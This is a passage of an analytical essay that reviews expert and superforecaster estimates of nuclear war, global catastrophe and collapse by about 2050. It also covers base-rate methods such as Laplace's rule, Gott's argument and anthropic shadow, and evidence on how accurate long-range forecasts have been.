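In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed a larger group, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, about nuclear weapons alone. They asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, the hundredth anniversary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%. The typical participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

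The more worried participants pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, new military technology and the decay of arms control treaties. The less worried ones said that deterrence has worked for a long time, safety mechanisms have improved, and most nuclear states are likely to act rationally. Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but not by a wide margin over one between the United States and China, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, or Israel and Iran.

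Some of the most useful answers were conditional. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that half of the total risk comes from the quarter of futures in which China invades. The median expert thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but put the chance of one at only 5%. The experts also thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear states, would halve the risk. They gave that network a 15% chance of being built.

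Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe. A fair number were from South Asia, but very few were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where most of the wars in question would start. Williams and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it seems a serious one for a forecast that depends on how governments in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang would behave.

The threshold of 10 million deaths is far below the XPT's tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, so a war that killed 50 million would count as a nuclear catastrophe in the 2024 study but not in the XPT. In a 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 11 nuclear experts gave a 29% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 50 years, which is about 0.7% a year. The 2024 experts' figure for 10 million deaths works out at about 0.25% a year, and the XPT nuclear experts' figure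 for a tenth of humanity at about 0.12%. The probabilities fall as the events get worse, as they should. But on these figures, nearly half of the wars that killed 10 million people would kill 800 million, which is hard to believe unless nuclear winter is real.

The superforecasters' answers are not very consistent with each other. Their XPT estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity is about 0.06% a year, while their 2024 estimate for 10 million deaths is about 0.05%. A war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the larger event cannot be more likely. The two groups of superforecasters were not the same and answered two years apart, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. Still, the mismatch suggests that the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk is too small to rely on.

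### Diamond, Ord and Metaculus

The highest well-known figure comes from Jared Diamond, the geographer who wrote *Collapse*. In a 2019 interview with *New York* magazine, he put the chance that "the world as we know it" would collapse by about 2050 at 49%. He was mainly thinking of fisheries, forests, soil and fresh water, which people are using faster than nature replaces them, and he argued that globalisation has made it possible for all societies to collapse together. He did not give a definition of collapse that anyone could check, and he seems to have used 49% to mean "about even" rather than calculated it.

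The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is about 4.5% per 25 years. His figure covers unrecoverable collapses but not recoverable ones, however many people those kill. Of the nearly 17 percentage points, AI accounts for 10, engineered pandemics for about 3, and nuclear war for 0.1. If the XPT superforecasters were right that nuclear weapons have a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, Ord's 0.1% would mean that about one in forty such wars would cause an existential catastrophe.

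Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has a question very close to the XPT's on global catastrophe by 2100. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that its users gave 30% in the summer of 2022, when the superforecasters gave 9%, and 38% by the summer of 2023. Their estimate for a catastrophe due to AI rose from 6% to 15% over that year, which accounts for most of the increase. Alexander suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

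The last column of the next table converts each estimate to a 25-year period, assuming a constant hazard rate. The converted estimates are still for different events.

| Who | What has to happen | Period | Estimate | Per 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 2022 to 2050 | 3.85% | 3.4% |
| XPT experts | The same | 2022 to 2100 | 20% | 7% |
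| Metaculus users, 2023 | Nearly the same | 2023 to 2100 | 38% | 14% |
| Superforecasters in Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 2024 to 2045 | 1% | 1.2% |
| Experts in Williams and colleagues | The same | 2024 to 2045 | 5% | 6% |
| Ord | Humanity permanently loses its long-term potential | A century from 2020 | 17% | 4.5% |
| Diamond | "The world as we know it" collapses | 2019 to about 2050 | 49% | 42% |

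Ord's 4.5% and the superforecasters' 3.4% are close, but Ord's figure is for a far worse event. The superforecasters think most catastrophes would leave billions of people alive and perhaps able to rebuild, so they would presumably give Ord's event a much lower probability. They put extinction, which is one form of Ord's event, at only 1% by 2100.

### Why the groups disagree

Alexander noticed that the two groups in the XPT gave similar answers to questions with a clear record to work from, such as how much the planet would warm and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events that have never happened.

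Forecasters usually start with the base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past, but participants disagreed about the base rate for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two cases in 77 years. One team wrote that choices like these could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Participants with higher forecasts also gave more weight to the Cold War's near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis. Estimating a probability from near misses requires judgement about which incidents count and how close each one came to nuclear war.

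The nuclear experts and the superforecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter. The experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, but more than seven times their probability of extinction. The Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about the effects of soot from a nuclear war than about whether a war would happen.

The disagreement over AI is deeper. Hadshar summarises the teams' written arguments. Sceptics doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon, and thought it would be very hard for a machine to kill people in large numbers, let alone hunt down those in remote places. They also expected governments to regulate AI and people to keep it away from critical systems. Others replied that companies would give AI control of those systems because it would run them more cheaply, and that safety research was progressing more slowly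 than AI.

Different expectations about when AI will arrive explain some of the gap but not most of it. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to replace human labour in every field, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts still thought extinction about six times as likely as the superforecasters did, even when both groups assumed the same technology.

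It is also unclear how much expertise the experts had. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts who signed up dropped out, as did a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed through months of debate may have been more worried about existential risk than their colleagues from the start. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, mostly in politics and economics, and may be too quick to assume that nothing unprecedented will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term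 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Why discussion moved so few people

Participants in the XPT mostly did not move closer together as they exchanged evidence, though people who reason well and respect each other's judgement ought to. This was true even of the most active participants, and even with money on offer for changing minds. When the organisers contacted a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most stood by their earlier forecasts.

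Participants have blamed the format. McCluskey thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly, and would have preferred to focus on the few points that the disagreement depended on. Another participant, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, said he waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. These complaints are believable, and the format can't have helped.

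But a later project largely removed those problems and got nearly the same result. Karger, the Institute's research director, describes it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The Institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they strongly disagreed about AI. The worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, understood each other's arguments by the end, but the two sides barely converged.

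The project also looked for events before 2030 whose outcomes would bring the two sides closer together. The best one it found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. If that is right, most of the disagreement will probably last beyond 2030.

Despite their different headline forecasts, both sides gave a chance of about 90% that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the worried side gave 40%. So a large part of the dispute was about how soon things might go wrong. Karger thinks another part comes from general views about how fragile the world is and how well institutions respond to danger. That would fit the finding that people who gave high risks for AI also gave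 high risks for war and disease.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the XPT results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation. People look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and they do it more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everybody else was. This pattern fits the explanation, but it does not show that their forecasts are wrong, since someone who correctly expected AI to develop slowly at first and become dangerous later would make the same ones. The explanation could also apply to the sceptics, who had just as little to fear from being wrong about 2100.

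### From a catastrophe to a collapse

None of these studies asked directly about collapse. Diamond did use the word, but he was giving an opinion in an interview. Getting from the studies' figures to the chance of a collapse takes two further numbers. Write G for a global catastrophe within the window and C, as before, for a collapse:

$$P(C)=P(G)\times P(C\mid G)+P(C\text{ without }G)$$

The first missing number is the share of catastrophes that turn into collapses. The XPT figures give a minimum. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, too few to run an industrial economy, so every extinction is also a collapse. The superforecasters gave extinction 0.3% by 2050 and catastrophe 3.85%, so by their estimates at least one catastrophe in thirteen would end in collapse. The figures give no upper limit, since in principle every catastrophe could end that way. A catastrophe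 might kill 11% of humanity or 80%, and the forecasters did not say which they had in mind.

If the share is between 10% and 50%, the chance of collapse is between about 0.3% and 1.7% using the superforecasters' 3.4% for the window, and between 0.8% and 4% using the experts' inferred figure, which is about 8% after excluding the years already past. The assumed share affects the result more than the choice between the two groups does, and nobody has surveyed forecasters about that share.

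The second missing number is the chance of a slow collapse that never kills a tenth of humanity within any five-year period. Most people who model catastrophes seem to treat this chance as small before 2050, but Diamond evidently does not. If the superforecasters are right about catastrophe, at least 45 of the 49 percentage points in his estimate must come from collapses without sudden mass death, or from something milder than a collapse as defined here. The milder outcome seems more likely to be the explanation. A world with ruined fisheries, closed borders and much lower incomes would no longer be "the world as we know it", but it could still have power stations and universities.

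Estimating the risk of foreclosure requires another adjustment, because a catastrophe caused by machines that already outmatch humans would come too late to prevent machine intelligence. Presumably a large part of the AI risk in these forecasts is of this kind and should be subtracted. Some of it should stay, because a weaker system might help someone make a pathogen or start a war before the transition. The XPT's experts and superforecasters also disagreed most about AI, with estimates of catastrophe by 2050 that differed by a factor of seven. Their estimates for nuclear weapons, which could end industrial society before the transition, differed by a factor of less than two.

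## What survival so far says about the future

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide. Several simple rules turn a clean record like this into a probability for the next 25 years. None of them depends on a judgement about what the governments in Moscow or Beijing will do, so they are a useful check on the forecasters. But they all start from an assumption about how likely the event was before the record began, and 81 years is too short to correct a bad assumption.

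### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

The oldest rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Treat each year as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and assume at the start that every bias from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* years without the event, the chance that the next year also passes without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For nuclear use *n* is 81, so the next year has an 82/83 chance of staying quiet. If it does, the year after has an 83/84 chance, and so on. Multiply 25 of these fractions together and nearly everything cancels:

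$$\frac{82}{83}\times\frac{83}{84}\times\cdots\times\frac{106}{107}=\frac{82}{107}$$

The chance of at least one use in the next 25 years is the remaining 25/107, or about 23%.

The assumption that every bias is equally likely is called a prior. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, which gives more weight to biases close to 0% or 100%. With his prior, the chance of nuclear use next year is 0.6% instead of 1.2%, and the chance over 25 years is about 13%. Both priors are Beta distributions. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) also uses Beta distributions to test whether the sizes of wars changed between 1816 and 2007.

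The prior matters so much because a record with no events can rule out high risks but barely helps distinguish one low risk from another.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of use in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 44% | 22% |
| 3% | 8% | 53% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 72% |

Eighty-one years without a collapse make a yearly risk of 5% hard to believe. But surviving that long is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, even though a 1% risk makes a collapse in the next 25 years nearly nine times as likely.

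Laplace's prior is also a strange description of what anyone believed in 1945, because it gives a 90% chance that the yearly risk is above 10%. Someone might instead have given even odds to Laplace's prior and to the idea that deterrence makes nuclear use practically impossible. The years since then without nuclear use were certain if deterrence is perfect, but had a 1 in 82 chance under Laplace's prior. That person would therefore now be nearly sure that deterrence is perfect, and would put the 25-year risk at about 0.3%.

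The estimate also depends on which years are counted. If 1945 counts as a year with nuclear use, Laplace's rule gives 41% instead of 23%. A good reason to leave 1945 out is that only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. Starting the count in 1955, by which time both superpowers had the bomb, gives 26%.

All these calculations assume that the yearly risk never changes. Many people think it has fallen, because the great powers have not fought each other on the scale of the world wars since 1945. Aaron Clauset, an American computer scientist, tested this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He simulated the wars of 1823 to 2003 with a constant risk, and most of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. On his model, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century,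 or about 13% per 25 years. This does not show that the risk has stayed constant, because large wars are so rare that even a real decline would be hard to detect.

The 23% and 13% are probabilities of any nuclear use, including a single small bomb on a battlefield, after which both sides might stop. For civilisation to collapse, the war would have to spread to many cities, and the resulting famine would have to bring down industry in countries that no bomb had hit. If one use in ten led to a global catastrophe, the 23% would imply a 2.3% chance of catastrophe, in line with the 2% to 3% that the tournament's forecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2050. If a third of those catastrophes then became collapses, the probability of a collapse would be about 0.8%. Both fractions are guesses, and the record since 1945 contains no information about either.

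### What near misses add

The coin-toss method treats 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, as a quiet year. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by the American cryptographer Hellman, takes near misses into account, since a close call suggests that the risk of war is probably higher than the bare record implies. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the crisis at between one in three and even. With one such crisis in 81 years, those odds give a yearly risk of 0.4% to 0.6%, or 10% to 14% over 25 years, before counting any other incident. If the true odds in 1962 were one in a hundred, the 25-year risk from the same calculation would be 0.3%.

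Historians disagree about how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war. During the crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of launch. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts, in which the submarine never came close to firing.

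Hellman puts the overall risk that deterrence fails at about 1% a year, and claims only that this is the right order of magnitude. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War, which did. They decline to calculate a probability from the list because experts disagree so much about how close the other incidents came. Some of the incidents were also several steps away from war. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the break-up started to arm both of its bombs, according to Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*. An explosion there would have started a war only if someone had mistaken it for an attack.

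None of the incidents since 1945 led to a nuclear war, which limits how dangerous they can have been on average. If each of about 60 incidents had carried an independent 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 5%. At 1% each, it would have been 55%. A few may still have come very close to war. So the near misses are good evidence that deterrence is not practically perfect, but they are consistent with a wide range of risks, perhaps from 0.1% to 1% a year.

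### Gott's argument from present age

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of German politics, so he assumed only that he was seeing the Wall at a random point in its life. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and it would stand for another 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters had passed and it would stand for another two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years later, which is within that range.

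Gott published the general argument in *Nature* in 1993. He called the assumption the Copernican principle, after the astronomer who removed the Earth from its special place at the centre of the universe. If a thing has lasted for a time *A*, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* is

$$P(\text{future}>t)=\frac{A}{A+t}$$

For a 95% range, he left out the first and last 2.5% of the thing's life, so its remaining life is between *A*/39 and 39*A*. Industrial civilisation is about 266 years old if it began around 1760. The formula gives it a 266/291, or 91%, chance of lasting another 25 years.

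| What is ageing | Age in years | Chance that it ends within 25 years | 95% range for the years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation with nuclear weapons, from 1945 | 81 | 24% | 2 to 3,200 |
| Industrial civilisation, from 1760 | 266 | 9% | 7 to 10,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.01% | 5,100 to 7.8 million |

All three rows cover the same people, and only the start date has changed. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons created a new kind of danger has a reason to start in 1945, and someone who fears the exhaustion of coal and ore has a reason to start in 1760. Gott's argument provides no way to choose between these dates.

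The 24% in the first row is almost the same as Laplace's 23% because Laplace's formula becomes Gott's when the intervals are very short instead of a year long. So Gott's argument also contains a prior, although it seems not to need one.

The physicist Carlton Caves made this objection in detail in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, complaining that Gott ignores everything people know about the thing in question. Gott's formula gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180. Caves located the error more exactly in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). A visitor who arrives at a random moment will probably not arrive near the beginning or the end. But once the visitor knows the thing's age, the forecast depends on how long things that reach that age usually last, and the Copernican principle is compatible with any answer to that. Mortality tables provide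 the answer for women of 90, but there has been only one industrial civilisation, and it has not ended. Gott's formula is therefore a tolerable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but any real evidence about war or disease should override it.

Gott's argument also doesn't distinguish between kinds of ending. An essay on the science website Edge uses similar reasoning to conclude that humanity will probably die out within a million years, and adds that this doesn't show what the cause would be. Industrial civilisation could "end" in Gott's sense by turning into something better, and the arrival of machine intelligence might itself count as such an ending.

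### Naudé's estimates for industrial civilisation

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a discussion paper from the labour economists' network IZA, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) combines Gott's argument with several others. He first dates the start of industry, using figures for world output since the year 1. He finds the level of output above which the figures best fit a power law, a curve on which a few very large values account for most of the total. The world reached that level in 1700, which would make industrial civilisation 326 years old. Gott's formula then gives it between 8 and 13,000 more years, with a 7% chance of ending within 25.

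Naudé next applies the doomsday argument, which counts people instead of years. About 117 billion humans have been born. If each of us is equally likely to be anywhere in the full list of humans, past and future, there is an even chance that at most 117 billion more will be born. At today's 134 million births a year, that would take 873 years. If the population instead fell to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stayed there, it would take until about 5475. The argument implies that the chance of extinction in the next 25 years is just under 3%. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a revised version of the doomsday argument, puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

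Many philosophers reject the doomsday argument, though they disagree about where it goes wrong. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, appeals to the principle that people's confidence in an outcome should normally match its known chance. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people ever live. The doomsday argument implies that we should be almost certain of the smaller number, because we would be so early among 200 trillion people. Thomas's principle implies that we should stay at 50%, which seems right before the coin is tossed.

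Naudé's shortest estimates come from physics. All the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, the waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 414 years. He then supposes that superintelligent machines raise economic growth to 35% a year, and concludes that the oceans would boil about 26 years after the machines are invented.

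The figure of 26 years is an arithmetical slip. He takes energy use to grow at 0.9 times the rate of the economy, which gives 31.5% a year, but then divides by 35%. Dividing by 31.5% gives 30 years, which he also gives elsewhere in the paper. The 0.9 is doubtful as well, because he describes it as a correlation, which measures how closely two things move together, not how much one grows when the other does. The 400-year figure uses growth in energy use. At his estimate of economic growth, 1.84% a year, the boiling would take more than 500 years.

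Physical limits mean that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing at such rates for many centuries. But growth could slow long before the oceans boiled, as it does in most things that grow, so these limits can't be used to predict when a collapse would happen. Only the 7% from Gott's formula is an estimate of the chance that industrial civilisation will end in the next 25 years, and it depends on an argument that Caves has largely answered.

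### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record of human survival is not a fair sample of what could have happened. People can only look back from histories in which nothing killed everyone, so their past will look safe however dangerous the world really is.

In their simplest model, a disaster happens with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. For people who exist afterwards, the probability that the disaster is in their past is

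$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in any million years, and humanity would survive an eruption only one time in ten, survivors would find an eruption in the past million years in only one case out of eleven. They would estimate the chance at 9% when it is 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable information about events that would certainly kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, made the same point about physical disasters that would destroy the Earth. They estimated the risk from the ages of planets instead, and found that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

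Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that survivors should also count their own survival as evidence. He agrees that, among histories in which people survive, the record tends to understate the risk of disaster. But long survival also suggests that disasters are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose the chance of an eruption is either 1/2 or 1/11 in each period, and one eruption in ten is survivable. After 11 periods, people look back and find exactly one eruption. Among histories with survivors, that record is about four times as common at the higher rate, an effect called the anthropic shadow. But life survives all 11 periods in only 0.14% of histories at the higher rate, compared with 39% at the lower rate, which is about 280 times as many. Dividing 280 by four shows that the evidence favours the lower rate by roughly 70 to one. Counting eruptions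 without accounting for survival gives the same ratio.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history. She would exist even if volcanoes had killed everyone on Earth, so the anthropic shadow does not affect her, and she should estimate the risk from the number of eruptions. Jack, on Earth, knows everything that she knows. The only difference is that he could not have observed a fatal eruption, and it is hard to see why this should change his conclusion.

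Thomas admits that his answer depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances, which is disputed. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, also rejects the effect but describes its own argument as "extremely uncertain". Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. If he is right, our species' 200,000 years of survival are good evidence that the natural risk of extinction is small. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000.

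The dispute hardly matters for most collapses. If a collapse always leaves someone to look back, *Q* is 1 and the formula gives *P* exactly. A nuclear war in 1962, for example, would have left survivors who knew about it. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and they note that deep history contains little information about man-made dangers.

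A version of the worry could still apply, because a collapse would leave fewer people, and perhaps nobody with time to calculate base rates. People who ask the question are therefore more likely to live in a history without a collapse. If a war in 1962 had halved the number of people alive to ask today, the effect would be like a *Q* of one half, and the record would understate a small risk by a factor of about two. The choice of prior already creates much more uncertainty than that, and Thomas's reply would remove the bias entirely.

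### Do failed predictions of doom show that the danger is small?

The failure of past doomsday predictions doesn't show that the next warning will fail too, or that the danger is small. People have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but nothing on that scale happened.

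The first conclusion is often reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from it. The chance of a disaster differs from the chance that a particular prophecy comes true, because a disaster can come in a year that nobody named. The number of years people have lived with the danger limits how high the yearly risk can plausibly be, so ten thousand failed prophecies about 1999 are no better evidence about the risk of collapse than one year without a collapse.

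We also learn little about a forecaster when an event they never called likely doesn't happen. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) collects forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave this a 16% chance within a year, and the forecasting company Good Judgment gave it 5%. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%. None of these events happened. Someone who had trusted Samotsvety and Good Judgment equally should now shift only slightly, to weights of 47% and 53%. We would learn more from a long series of such forecasts, but these all concerned the same war and the same few decision-makers.

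People sometimes prevent a disaster by heeding warnings about it, which makes the warnings look wrong afterwards. In October 1962 most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb and then invade Cuba. They had a week to think in private, and several of them, along with the president, came to see how dangerous an attack would be and chose a naval blockade. Hellman reports that the Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons, which the Americans did not know about. Anyone who warned of nuclear war that week would now be counted as wrong.

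A clean record can also end suddenly. Before July 2000, no passenger had died in a crash of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Then one burst a tyre on the runway, fragments ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde had made so few flights that this single crash changed it from the safest airliner in the world, statistically, to the most dangerous. An engineer who had warned of the danger in 1995 would have seemed wrong for five years. Yet Hellman points out that Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners', and that more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank.

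Failed predictions are good evidence against the reasoning behind them. Ehrlich underestimated how quickly farmers could raise their yields, so anyone who now predicts famine from population growth alone has to explain why yields will not rise fast enough this time. *The Limits to Growth* is harder to judge because its deadline is 2072, although critics often count it among the failed prophecies. As Naudé quotes it, the book warned in 1972 that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends did not change.

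## How far a 25-year forecast can be tested

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 until 2050, when it will be too late to act on it. Until then, researchers can check how accurate past 25-year forecasts were, and whether the people who now give figures for 2050 are right about nearer dates. There is a little evidence on each point.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Old forecasts that give probabilities are hard to find. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, collected some in 1988 and 1997 during a larger study of expert judgement. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compares them with what happened.

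Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, either by secession or between neighbouring states. He chose things that change slowly but not never, and left out countries such as Iceland where the answer was obvious. People spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points.

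The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B=(f-x)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns are for an imaginary forecaster who used the actual frequency of such events as the probability for every case. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

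| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts did clearly better than the well-educated non-experts. For the 25-year questions, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Across all the time spans, when the experts put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

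Expertise made no difference to forecasts of border changes. One possible reason is that building a nuclear bomb takes years of visible engineering, and specialists know what to look for. Political scientists have no comparable understanding of why states break up.

Forecast errors grew with time for both borders and nuclear weapons, about two and a half times as fast for borders. Some of this growth is automatic, because few borders change in 5 years and a forecaster who always predicts no change therefore scores well over 5 years but badly over 25. A fairer measure is how far forecasters beat the base rate. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years. Averaging several people's forecasts helped at every time span, and most at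 25 years.

So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the good result depends on just three countries. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Pakistan was responding to India, so there were arguably only two separate events to predict. Tetlock and colleagues call their own questions easy and the period placid, and say they were surprised to find anything worth reporting. They also chose events that happened in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, whereas a worldwide collapse has never happened.

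### The tournament's first results

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, allows a more direct check because the people who estimated risks for 2050 and 2100 also answered questions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025, covers the 38 questions that had known answers by then, out of 172 (presumably counting each date as a separate question). The 38 questions concerned AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

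Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have ranked in about the bottom 3% of participants.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the recent trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or trends that continued. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

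The biggest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
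| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, since the same rapid progress in language models produced all of them. A fairer figure is probably the ratio for a single result, which is between 2 and 4. That is still decent evidence that the AI experts had a better idea of how fast AI was progressing.

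The AI specialists' better forecasts may not mean that experts are better in general. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters 0.32 million, when the real figure was 0.01 million. The same pattern would appear if specialists tended to expect a lot from their own field and AI happened to be a field where higher expectations were more accurate.

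The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any of the risks by 2100. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score a good deal, so a weak link could exist without showing up. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

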